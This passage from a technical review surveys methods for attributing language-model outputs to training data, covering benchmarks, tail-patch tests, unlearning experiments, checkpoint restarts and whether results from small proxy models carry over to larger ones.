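The remaining tasks test whether attribution can choose useful training data:

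- For pretraining, the researchers continued training a one-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on selected web pages. From the later of two checkpoints, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 49.8 per cent with random pages, 50.3 with pages chosen by BM25 or GradSim, and 50.6 with a classifier that picks educational text. GradSim needed 11 times the compute of random selection.
- For fine-tuning, they selected instruction examples to improve Llama 3 8B on one benchmark at a time. LESS and GradSim did slightly worse than random selection on all three benchmarks, and a weighted form of representation similarity did best on two.

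These results show that developers can often get the practical benefits from simpler methods, although data selection doesn't directly test causal accuracy.

### Paraphrases and anti-documents

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a larger benchmark, FakeWiki, with 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events. They further trained nine models of about one to eight billion parameters for three passes over these articles and their variants. They then asked five short questions about each article.

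Each article has paraphrases, as well as versions written from the answers alone that put the same facts in a different context. Any of these counts as a correct source. Each article also has anti-documents, which keep its subject, style and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed for the answers. A method that only matches topics will rank an anti-document as highly as the article.

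Li and colleagues also rewrote the questions in four ways. They tested eleven text-retrieval baselines and two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison of the model's internal states, while ScoringModel is a small network trained to match answers to their sources. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one correct source in the top 10. The baseline column shows the result of the best baseline for each model and question type.

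| Type of question | Best baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

Retrieval that looks good on plain questions can therefore fail badly on indirect ones. But Li and colleagues did not test influence functions or retrain without the top-ranked documents, and they caution that a high rank does not definitively show that a document caused the answer. ScoringModel also learned from thousands of answers with known sources, which are not available for an ordinary pretraining corpus.

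ScoringModel can use the target model's internal states, so it could in principle detect traces of training, but it might only be matching text. An experimenter could test this by giving it the same answers with internal states from a model that had not trained on the articles. If ScoringModel performed just as well, it would not be detecting what the target model had learned.

The models also appear to have trained on the anti-documents. An anti-document that changes a fact could therefore be the real source of a wrong answer, but the benchmark always counts tracing the answer to it as an error.

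### Facts in a real pretraining corpus

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to Cohere's Command R models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. To find documents containing the answers, they searched for keywords, asked a larger language model to read the top 500 documents for each question, and checked the matches by hand.

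The answer appeared in the top 500 for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. The top 500 is only 0.01 per cent of the sample, so EK-FAC clearly found some relevant text. For the reasoning questions, which were simple mathematics problems, the figures were 7 per cent and zero.

The factual percentages are not recall, because nobody knows how many documents in the sample stated each answer. Suppose the sample is one thousandth of the corpus. If 100 documents in the corpus state a fact, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

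$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 0.10,$$

and with 1,000 such documents it is 0.63. Ruis and colleagues think the larger model's figure is lower because its questions were more obscure. They also deliberately chose questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and there is little reason to expect a document with the right answer to have caused a wrong one.

The reasoning results suggest that documents often influence an answer without stating it. When Ruis and colleagues asked two models for the slope between two points, documents explaining the calculation in code or mathematics ranked among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. Documents also tended to have similar influence on different questions of the same type, but not on superficially similar questions that required no reasoning. A benchmark based only on whether documents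 contain the answer would count these explanations as errors. They may have helped the models answer, but Ruis and colleagues could not retrain the models without them to check.

### Whether fine-tuning results carry over

Fine-tuning exposes a model to facts under conditions unlike those of pretraining. CATT trained its model for 4 to 200 passes over at most a few thousand documents, whereas Olmo 3 7B is trained for one pass over 3.87 billion. CATT's training also changed the model drastically. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5 per cent to between 20 and 34 per cent in the three models the researchers tested. Attribution in such a model mostly has to explain the effects of a small, heavily repeated dataset.

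Finding the true source is much harder in a larger corpus. If one in a thousand unrelated documents outranks it, that means two or three documents in a pool of 2,500, but nearly four million in the Olmo corpus. A method that is almost perfect in a small pool may therefore be useless for searching the full corpus.

Tracing a fact to a single document, which TRAK and EK-FAC did fairly well in CATT, is also unlikely to matter much in pretraining. The CATT model had trained on that document 200 times. In the Hubble experiments with planted canaries, a single copy had only a slight effect, and Chang and colleagues found that gains from one exposure soon fade, so a fact that appears once in a pretraining corpus will often leave no effect to trace. The facts a model reliably knows are mostly ones that many documents state, and in CATT those were the hardest for the original methods to trace.

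The relation between cross-entropy and log-odds gradients holds for any model, but the benefit of changing the loss depends on how confidently the model predicts the important tokens. Repeated passes over the data make it very confident, and even the FTRACE-TREx models in the removal test were trained for about five passes. After a single pass, a model would usually be less confident about a rare fact, so cross-entropy would shrink the gradient less and changing the loss might help less. A model may be as confident about common facts as it is after fine-tuning, but the sources of those facts are spread over many more documents.

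BM25's strength at finding supporting text seems to carry over to pretraining corpora, since it also beat TrackStar at finding such text in one. It is less certain how strongly the text each method selects influences the model. The best evidence that gradient methods can find influential documents BM25 misses comes from FTRACE-TREx, where a 300-million-parameter model learned from short sentences with one part hidden.

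## Testing attributions on the large model without retraining it

Removing examples and retraining many times was feasible in the FTRACE-TREx experiments because the model had only 300 million parameters. For a model of several billion parameters, training the finished model a little more on a document, or making it unlearn the document, takes far less compute than retraining it. These interventions give causal evidence about the large model itself, but only indirect evidence about what happened during its training.

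### One extra training step

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, propose a test called tail-patch:

1. Record the probability that the finished model assigns to the query's answer.
2. Take one training step on the document that the attribution method ranks first, using the settings from pretraining.
3. Measure the probability again and record the change.
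4. Go back to the finished model and repeat with the next document, down to the tenth.
5. Average the changes over the documents and the queries.

In symbols, the score for the top $k$ documents is

$$\text{TP}_k=\frac{1}{|Q|\,k}\sum_{q\in Q}\;\sum_{z\in A_k(q)}\big[p(q\mid\theta_z)-p(q\mid\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ are the finished model's parameters, $\theta_z$ are the parameters after one step on document $z$, and $A_k(q)$ contains the method's top $k$ documents for query $q$. If steps on the chosen documents raise an answer's probability from 20 per cent to 21 per cent on average, the score for that query is 1 percentage point.

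The test takes little compute because it trains only on the retrieved documents. Ten documents for each of 5,415 queries take 54,150 steps. Even at the maximum passage length of 2,048 tokens, that is about 111 million tokens, or 1/2,900 of the training run in the paper. A larger model increases the compute for the test and the training run in proportion, so the ratio stays the same. Finding the documents takes much more compute, since a gradient method has to process the whole corpus first.

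### TrackStar at eight billion parameters

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues used tail-patch to evaluate TrackStar on a model with eight billion parameters. They had trained it for two passes over the English part of C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. TrackStar ranked every passage, without sampling or filtering by keyword. Storing its compressed gradients took 87 terabytes, which limited how much gradient detail the researchers could keep.

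The queries were facts in template sentences, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". Each query contained the correct answer, even when the model would have given a wrong one. The researchers searched C4 and, separately, 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The table gives the percentage of facts for which a text stating the fact reached the top 10, and the tail-patch score in percentage points. Gradient cosine is TrackStar without its main curvature correction.

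| Method | Wikipedia: fact found | Wikipedia: tail-patch | C4: fact found | C4: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | 0.52 | – | – |
| BM25 | 77.3 | 0.41 | 84.5 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 79.4 | 0.31 | 82.6 | 0.54 |
| TRAK | 0.1 | −0.02 | – | – |
| Gradient cosine | 41.3 | 0.71 | 39.3 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 49.6 | 0.90 | 51.5 | 2.11 |

BM25 is much better at finding text that states a fact, while TrackStar is better at finding text that changes the model's predictions. On C4, a training step on one of TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability 2.5 times as much as a step on one of BM25's. On Wikipedia, training on the text TrackStar chose raised it more than training on the sentences labelled as stating the fact. The removal experiment on FTRACE-TREx found the same difference between the methods, so either result is less likely to be an accident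 of one test.

The model trained on C4, so it could have learned the facts from the C4 passages. The Wikipedia sentences come from a separate dataset, and their scores show only how training on a sentence now would affect the model.

The size of the search greatly affected TRAK's result. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when the researchers used only 300 distractors per query, as earlier studies had, but 0.001 when they used all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute most of the failure to the kind of gradient TRAK uses and to its not rescaling gradients to equal length.

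Many of the passages TrackStar retrieves do not state the fact. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40 per cent of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40 per cent mentioned at least part of one name. Across all facts, 62 per cent of the passages contained at least part of the answer. Such passages may simply make the model more likely to give that answer to any question. For instance, when the model wrongly named English as the language of the publication *Présent*, one highly ranked page consisted of repeated notices that an entry was available only in English and other languages.

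Tail-patch counts this kind of influence in full. That is reasonable for explaining the output, since a general tendency to answer "English" may be the real cause, but misleading for finding where the model learned a particular fact. An experimenter could distinguish this tendency from knowledge of the fact by measuring whether the same training step also raises the probability of "English" for other publications.

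### Fine-tuning data at 7 and 70 billion parameters

*LoRIF* applies tail-patch to a version of Olmo 3 7B fine-tuned for reasoning and to the open model Apertus-70B. The methods ranked fine-tuning examples, 2.2 million for Olmo and 3.8 million for Apertus, so the results are not direct evidence about tracing behaviour to the pretraining corpus. The queries were each model's own responses to 1,000 prompts.

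The developers of Olmo and Apertus trained them with very large batches, so reusing their settings was impractical. *LoRIF* instead takes one step on a batch of the top 8 examples for Olmo or the top 48 for Apertus, with the learning rate tuned by hand to change the model noticeably without ruining it. Methods can therefore be compared fairly within each model, but scores can't be compared between the two models.

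A language model also rated how relevant each method's top example was to the query, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). The table shows these ratings beside the tail-patch scores, which are percentages.

| Model | Method | Relevance | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Representation similarity | 2.83 | 0.144 ± 0.04 |
| Olmo 3 7B | LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546 ± 0.04 |
| Olmo 3 7B | LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986 ± 0.07 |
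| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 2.24 | 0.177 ± 0.04 |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 2.91 | 0.391 ± 0.04 |

Representation similarity's tail-patch score was about a quarter of LoGRA's and a seventh of LoRIF's, yet someone judging the methods by reading their top examples would rank it ahead of LoGRA and only slightly behind LoRIF.

LoRIF outperforms LoGRA on Olmo because it keeps more detail from each gradient. When it projected gradients as coarsely as LoGRA does, it scored 0.495, slightly below LoGRA. The version in the table starts with 64 times as many numbers per gradient but compresses them, so it needs less than half of LoGRA's storage.

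*LoRIF* also checks tail-patch against retraining on GPT2-small. Methods with a higher tail-patch score also had a higher LDS, and the points lay close to a straight line. Most of the points are gradient methods with different amounts of compression, though, so a more exact version of the same calculation would naturally do better on both measures. Representation similarity, the only method that does not use gradients, was furthest from the line. The check therefore supports using tail-patch to compare gradient methods with one another more than to compare them with BM25, which was not included.

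### Why the test favours gradient methods

A short calculation shows why that comparison may be unfair. Let $L(q)=-\log p(q)$ be the query loss, and suppose the extra step is ordinary gradient descent with a small learning rate $\eta$. Then

$$p(q\mid\theta_z)-p(q\mid\theta)\approx\eta\,p(q\mid\theta)\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}\nabla L(z).$$

The simplest gradient methods score documents by the product of the two gradients. Ranking documents by this product would give the best possible tail-patch result for small steps, even if none of those documents had affected the original training. A high tail-patch result shows that a method predicts the effect of a gradient step well, which is less surprising for a method built from gradients than for a word search.

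The plain product did badly in practice. On C4, it scored 0.04 after correction for the typical size of each gradient component, compared with 1.95 when Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues also rescaled whole gradients to equal length. They find this somewhat surprising and suggest that rescaling removes noise. Gradient clipping could be another reason. Many training recipes limit the length of an update, so a passage with a huge gradient produces no larger a step than others, and only the direction of its gradient matters. If their recipe used clipping, rescaling would bring the attribution score closer to the effect of the training step used in the test.

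Gradient methods do not always do better, however. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reports the opposite order, with BM25 ahead of TrackStar. Its tail-patch test takes one step on all the top passages together and measures the absolute change in the likelihood of a generated sentence, as a percentage of the original likelihood. For the top ten passages on a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, BM25 scored 57.0, TrackStar 8.9 and random passages 8.8. The paper also checks its tail-patch results by retraining for four queries.

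That experiment left out the part of TrackStar's curvature correction that depends on the queries, and taking the absolute value counts in favour of passages that made the sentence less likely. The steps were also so large that, on a second model trained on Project Gutenberg books, ten random passages changed the likelihood by 50 per cent, so part of each score there probably reflects general disturbance to the model. Until someone runs both versions of the test on the same model, the two papers' results will be hard to reconcile, and TrackStar's lead over BM25 is best read as a result about short factual answers under one set of training settings.

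### A step now and a document met earlier

Tail-patch measures the effect of adding a copy of a document, whereas attribution concerns the effect of removing the copy already in the corpus. These effects can differ greatly. In the earlier example with the loss curve $1+4e^{-5w}$, removing both documents that state the fact raises the loss by 4.0, but adding a third lowers it by only 0.0002. A document that the model has learned from thoroughly can therefore have almost no effect in this test.

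Effects on probability are also harder to detect when the model already knows the answer well. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, a small fixed change in the log-odds changes the probability in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so the effect is about 25 times as large at $p=0.5$ as at $p=0.99$. An average over queries therefore depends mostly on facts the model is unsure of. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suspect a related problem in TrackStar, which retrieved fewer passages that stated the fact or mentioned the names for the most common facts, perhaps because the model had learned these facts early and their gradients had since shrunk.

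The test also measures the gain immediately after the step, but such gains shrink with later training. In the experiments that injected invented facts into OLMo, tail-patch would have favoured exact copies over paraphrases, although the difference between them did not last. An experimenter could continue training on ordinary text for a few hundred steps before measuring the probability again, and compare the result with a control run that omits the document. This would take hundreds of times as much compute per document, so it would suit a small sample better than thousands of queries.

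These problems are probably milder in the *LoRIF* experiments, because the models had trained on the fine-tuning examples much more recently than on most of their pretraining data.

### Unlearning in place of removal

Unlearning tries to undo training on chosen documents. The usual method raises the loss on a "forget" set while keeping the loss low on a "retain" set of other text. Let $g_F$ and $g_R$ be the gradients of the loss on the two sets. NGDiff, one such method, repeats the update

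$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{g_R}{\lVert g_R\rVert}-\frac{g_F}{\lVert g_F\rVert}\right).$$

Dividing by the lengths stops either set from dominating. To test an attribution method, experimenters unlearn the documents it ranks highest, unlearn a random set in a separate run, and compare how much each run damages the ability in question.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used this test on Olmo 3 7B to find which parts of the pretraining corpus support social reasoning and which support science and mathematics. They sorted the corpus by 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 bins, such as customer support pages about literature. They drew at most 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.68 million in total, and used TrackStar to score each document's influence on four benchmarks. They considered the scores of single documents too noisy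 to interpret, so they averaged them within each bin.

The bin averages for SocialIQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday social situations, had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of any other benchmark, while the other three correlated with one another at 0.76 or more. SocialIQA's highest-scoring bin, customer support pages about literature, had a negative score for the other three.

The main unlearning test worked with documents, not with whole bins. For each topic and benchmark, the researchers unlearned the 200 documents with the highest scores and, separately, random documents from the same topic. They repeated this with three seeds, giving 72 pairs per benchmark. Matlin and colleagues report the median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning the high-scoring documents, in percentage points:

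| Benchmark | Extra loss | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The SocialIQA result is good evidence that the scores identify something more specific than the topic. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about 0.00001 suggests, because the three seeds for a topic reuse the same high-scoring documents. A test that treats each topic as one observation gives a p-value of 0.022. Two of the other benchmarks showed little or no effect, and on ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents lowered accuracy slightly more than unlearning the high-scoring ones. That reversal is hard to interpret because almost nothing the researchers unlearned affected ARC-Challenge. In a separate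 set of 25 runs aimed at this benchmark, accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

The size of the random sets is also unclear. The paper reports that they have as many documents as the targeted sets, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), a later page from the same project, lists 1,000 random documents and 200 targeted ones. If the later figures are right, the SocialIQA result may be more impressive, because the smaller set did more damage. In that case, the larger random sets might partly explain the ARC-Challenge reversal.

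The test gives less support to the map of bins. It compares documents within a topic, so it does not show whether the high-scoring topics matter more than the others. When Matlin and colleagues unlearned 2,000 documents from one topic at a time, the damage was mostly hard to distinguish from that of unlearning random documents from the whole corpus. The highest-scoring bin for both MMLU benchmarks was in the industry topic, yet unlearning documents from that topic had little effect on either benchmark. They report that unlearning also had a selective effect on two other open models, Comma and DCLM, although the map of influential text differed between corpora.

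The whole project took about 37,000 processor-hours, of which unlearning used 6,000. One full training run of Olmo 3 7B takes about 214,000.

### How unlearning differs from never having trained

Unlearning goes much further than deletion, although Ai2, which released Olmo 3, presents the experiment as a test of what would happen if researchers deleted the data that most shaped an ability. Matlin and colleagues continued until the model predicted the 200 chosen documents as badly as the original model predicted shuffled versions of them, unless a limit on training steps or general damage to the model stopped the run first. A model that had never trained on those documents would still predict them far better than shuffled text, because it would have learned the same language and subjects from the rest of the corpus.

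The result may therefore depend more on what the documents resemble than on what the model learned from them. Making a model bad at predicting conversations could harm its social reasoning even if it had learned nothing from the conversations chosen for unlearning. A useful control would be to unlearn similar documents that were never in the training data. If this did as much damage, the experiment would show that the text and the benchmark draw on the same abilities, but not that the model acquired those abilities from the chosen documents.

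Unlearning resembles the PBRF, in which a finished model becomes worse at predicting one document while its other predictions stay mostly the same. Unlearning is therefore closer to what influence functions estimate than to retraining, so influence functions could predict the effects of unlearning well and still predict those of retraining less well.

Unlearning also damages abilities it does not target, and the damage can differ between the targeted and random sets. *OriginBlame* (2026), which introduces a tool for tracing training records to their sources, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned on questions and answers from Chinese Wikipedia. Unlearning random records harmed the model's predictions on the remaining text more than unlearning the same number of records from a chosen source. The paper suggests this is because random records resemble the rest of the corpus, so unlearning them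 also harms predictions on the rest. In an attribution test, this would make the random control too harmful and could hide a real effect. Matlin and colleagues drew their random documents from the same topic, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

The collateral damage found also depends on how it is measured. *OriginBlame* found no consistent difference in collateral damage when it scored the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones instead of perplexity. Ai2 describes a study of Olmo models in which measures of collateral damage also disagreed, and knowledge that appeared often in the training data was harder to erase. An ability may therefore survive unlearning because many other documents support it, as in the removal tests.

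### Restarting from a checkpoint

Repeating the last part of training without certain documents avoids most of these problems. The experimenter starts two runs from the same checkpoint, with the same data order and optimizer settings, and leaves the documents out of one. The difference between the finished models is the actual effect of removing the documents, including any changes from later training, such as forgetting and interactions with later text. This only works for documents that come after the checkpoint.

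The restarts that Nadkarni and colleagues ran on OLMo 2 began early in pretraining and lasted at most 500 steps. Researchers have also repeated later stages in full. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a harmful behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 during direct preference optimization, a stage of fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each attribution method, Goodfire either removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs or swapped the preferred and rejected responses in them, then repeated the stage from the checkpoint before it. It compared the resulting models with one retrained on the unmodified data.

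This design suits behaviours that developers notice only after training. Nobody planted the harmful behaviour. The saved checkpoints show at which stage it appeared, so the experimenters know which data to search. The design works less well if the model acquired a behaviour gradually over several stages, as may have happened in Rosser and Lee's filtering experiments.

A similar experiment on the last two stages of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining would cover 150 billion tokens and cost about $11,000 per run at the earlier price. Using three seeds would require six runs, three without the chosen documents and three unmodified, for a total of about $65,000, compared with $2.6 million for six full runs. The experimenter could also compute tail-patch scores for the same documents on the finished model and check whether the scores predict the measured effects. Including documents chosen by BM25 would show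 whether the test is fair to methods that do not use gradients.

Many of the effects would probably be small, because the model has already trained on 5.93 trillion tokens by the checkpoint. If the model can still reproduce a fact after training resumes without the later documents that state it, those documents were unnecessary at that point. Earlier documents may still have been essential, and testing them requires restarting from an earlier checkpoint and training for longer.

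## Whether data changes affect small and large models alike

Restarting from a checkpoint cannot test the effect of documents the model saw before it, so researchers often retrain small models instead. They may assume that a change of training data shifts small and large models in the same direction, so that a corpus that works well for the small model also works well for the large one. Or they may assume that attribution scores computed on the small model predict how the large model would respond to losing particular documents. The evidence for the first assumption is much stronger, but it concerns whole corpora and does not support conclusions about single documents.

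### Changing the whole corpus

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on the same ten datasets and compared their losses. Six of the datasets came from different sources: a random mix of web and other text, scientific papers from two collections, books, Wikipedia, and documentation from code repositories. Selection algorithms produced the other four, three to improve performance on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD and one to harm it. The reference model had 760 million parameters, and the proxies had between 40 million and 760 million. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

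The table compares the reference model with a 57-million-parameter proxy that took 1/175 as much compute to train. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the reference model's loss across the ten training sets that is accounted for by a straight line predicting it from the proxy's loss.

| Test set | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.99 |
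| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 |
| SQuAD (questions about a given passage) | 0.65 |

An appendix gives the small model about 80 million parameters and 85 times less compute, so the exact gap between the models is uncertain. The SQuAD $R^2$ of 0.65 is based on only ten points, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

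The smallest proxy used 370 times less compute than the reference model. Its losses still tracked the reference model's on four of the test sets, but Khaddaj and colleagues report that they tracked poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA. They are more positive in their appendix, where they describe the correlation at the same compute gap as very strong, though slightly weaker on some tasks.

A proxy can be informative about a task it cannot do. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, small models scored no better than guessing, yet their losses closely followed those of the reference model. This is possible because the loss falls whenever the right answer becomes more probable, while accuracy changes only when that answer overtakes the wrong ones.

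The agreement was also high for the great majority of individual HellaSwag questions, but much more mixed for those in SQuAD. Looking at individual questions brings the result closer to attribution, but each data change still replaces an entire corpus. The small models' losses on C4 differed by roughly 1 between training sets, about a thousand times the effect of removing one document in the earlier leave-one-out example.

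### Choosing between similar corpora

Developers mostly compare versions of a web corpus that differ in filtering or deduplication, and they usually do so with small training runs. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how often this leads to the right choice. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models. The project used about 820,000 processor-hours, nearly four times as many as one training run of Olmo 3 7B.

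DataDecide tested whether the better of two pretraining corpora at a small model size was also better at 1 billion parameters, judged by results on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2 per cent of the compute, picked the better corpus in around 80 per cent of the 300 possible pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results at several model sizes and extrapolating, which could account for one corpus overtaking another as models grow. None made better decisions than comparing corpora at a single size with the same compute. The trends crossed frequently, but real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation in accuracy between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora.

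How well small-model results predict the best corpus for a large model depends heavily on the benchmark. Results from tiny models could predict which corpus would do best on the science questions of ARC-Easy, using 100,000 times less compute than the target run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing short of the target run was informative. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy often helped. It raised the share of correct predictions from near chance to 80 per cent on two coding benchmarks that were too hard for the small models, but did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

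Magnusson and colleagues explain much of this by comparing the difference in results between corpora with the variation between seeds. A small run can identify the better corpus when the difference is large relative to the variation. A single document's effect is usually too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds, so an 80 per cent success rate on corpora doesn't indicate what small runs could show about individual documents.

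### How the learning rate can reverse the result

All 1,050 models use a learning rate set by model size, whatever the corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this makes the comparison fragile, because each corpus has its own best learning rate. In AI companies, one team usually picks the data and another then tunes the settings for it, so it is more useful to know which corpus produces the better model after tuning.

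They trained GPT2-Small on a web corpus called DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. At one ordinary learning rate DCLM gave the better model, and at a slightly higher one the stricter version did. Their explanation starts from a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ the training loss and $L_{\text{val}}$ the loss on test text, a step changes the test loss by about

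$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\nabla L+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla L^{\top}H\,\nabla L,$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the test loss. The first term measures how well the training text's gradient lines up with the test text's, and the second measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose the gradient product is 2 for corpus A and 1.5 for corpus B, and the curvature products are 8 and 2. At $\eta=0.01$, A lowers the loss by 0.0196 and B by 0.0149. At $\eta=0.2$, A lowers it by 0.24 and B by 0.26, so the order has reversed.

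Wang and colleagues then compared 23 corpora in more than 20,000 training runs, tuning the large models separately for each corpus. With standard learning rates, the small models' ranking of the corpora correlated below 0.75 with GPT2-Large's, and the correlation was near zero or negative on many individual kinds of text and benchmarks. With learning rates below $10^{-4}$, the correlation between the rankings rose above 0.92 for all three small architectures tested. Wang and colleagues recommend learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, one or two orders of magnitude below normal. A proof for a much simpler kind of model supports the idea that the order of two corpora becomes stable when the model is wide enough and the steps are small enough.

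These results look worse for ordinary proxies than those of Khaddaj and colleagues, but many of the 23 corpora here are variations on the same text, so small disturbances can reorder them. Retuning only the large models also adds a difference between the large and small runs. Khaddaj and colleagues compared ten corpora as different as books and code documentation, which small disturbances are much less likely to reorder.

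Unlike data selection, attribution needs a counterfactual that keeps the original training settings, because nobody would retune a model after removing one document. A tiny learning rate makes the first term dominate, and that term is the same product of gradients that the simplest attribution methods use. Small and large models may well agree on that term, but attribution has to measure what a document did in a run with an ordinary learning rate, where the other terms matter too. A small model trained at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ would also probably memorise few facts from single pages.

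The large models in these studies are also small by current standards. Training Khaddaj and colleagues' reference model took about $7\times10^{19}$ operations, or 1/3,600 of the number needed for training Olmo 3 7B. Their smallest proxy began to fail at a gap in compute about one-tenth as large.

### Attribution scores from a stand-in model

Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether attribution scores from small models predict the behaviour of a large one, but they used image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores with networks of different widths and measured the scores' LDS against the largest network. On ImageNet (1.2 million labelled photographs), LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from a network about 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs), LDS fell sharply only when the network was smaller still.

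This is direct evidence for the claim about scores, but the setting was favourable. The networks differed only in width, the researchers used a technique that keeps one set of training settings suitable for every width, and each network saw its images 20 or 30 times. The scores were also already weak, with an LDS of 0.21, so they had little room to fall. Khaddaj and colleagues caution that better attribution methods might depend on size differently.

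Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) include a language model in their experiments in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They consider an outsider, such as a publisher seeking payment, who has the training data but cannot inspect the commercial model trained on it. The outsider trains a stand-in on the same data and computes TRAK scores on the stand-in. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with 50 retrained copies of the target model.

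| Target | Model that supplied the scores | Parameters relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1 | 0.458 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.5 | 0.448 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.5 | 0.287 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design | 1 | 0.324 |
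| ResNet-9 (images) | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.099 |

They conclude that a similar architecture matters more than a similar size. The image results support this, since a tiny network with an architecture similar to the target's did better than a larger, less similar one. The music results fit less well, because adding three layers of the same kind lowered the score by more than a third. Training the stand-in to imitate the target's outputs made almost no difference, which suggests that two models can give similar outputs but have quite different gradients.

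For GPT-2, a stand-in with 3 per cent of the parameters kept about 60 per cent of the LDS. But the training set was only 4,656 passages of Wikipedia text, and in the same study a copy of GPT-2 that had never trained on those passages produced scores with an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 for the model that had. With 50 retrained models the difference may be noise, but the untrained copy was evidently no worse. Its scores cannot reflect what the target learned from the passages, so they must reflect how GPT-2 represents the relationship between passages and queries. A stand-in could capture much of that without resembling the target's training. BM25 would have been a useful comparison, but the study doesn't include it.

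Results from fine-tuning data are similarly mixed for larger models. In their rewriting experiments, Luo and colleagues also used rankings from OLMo 2 1B to choose the examples for three other models. The effect was sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker than with each model's own ranking, and they call the evidence preliminary. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) ranked examples in three datasets of wrong advice and compared the effect of removing the most influential fifth with that of removing the least influential fifth. Rankings transferred between model families, but a model's own scores generally worked best. Among Qwen models, a ranking could transfer well from one size to another but poorly in reverse, and a source model closer in size was not reliably better. Both studies changed sizeable groups of examples, so neither tests whether two models agree about any single example.

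### From a data source to a single document

A survey, *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), describes influence estimates from small proxies as highly correlated with those from larger models. The most direct figures for language models do not fit that description. Khaddaj and colleagues gave each of 80 million pretraining examples a TRAK score for its influence on a benchmark, using models of three sizes. An appendix reports the rank correlations between the scores:

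| Models compared | LAMBADA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| 350M and 760M | 0.28 | 0.089 |
| 125M and 350M | 0.22 | 0.087 |
| 125M and 760M | 0.16 | 0.054 |

These are scores for a whole benchmark, and agreement on a single question would probably be even lower. Agreement between image classifiers also falls as the difference in their sizes grows. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.70 between the two largest networks and 0.14 between the largest and the smallest.

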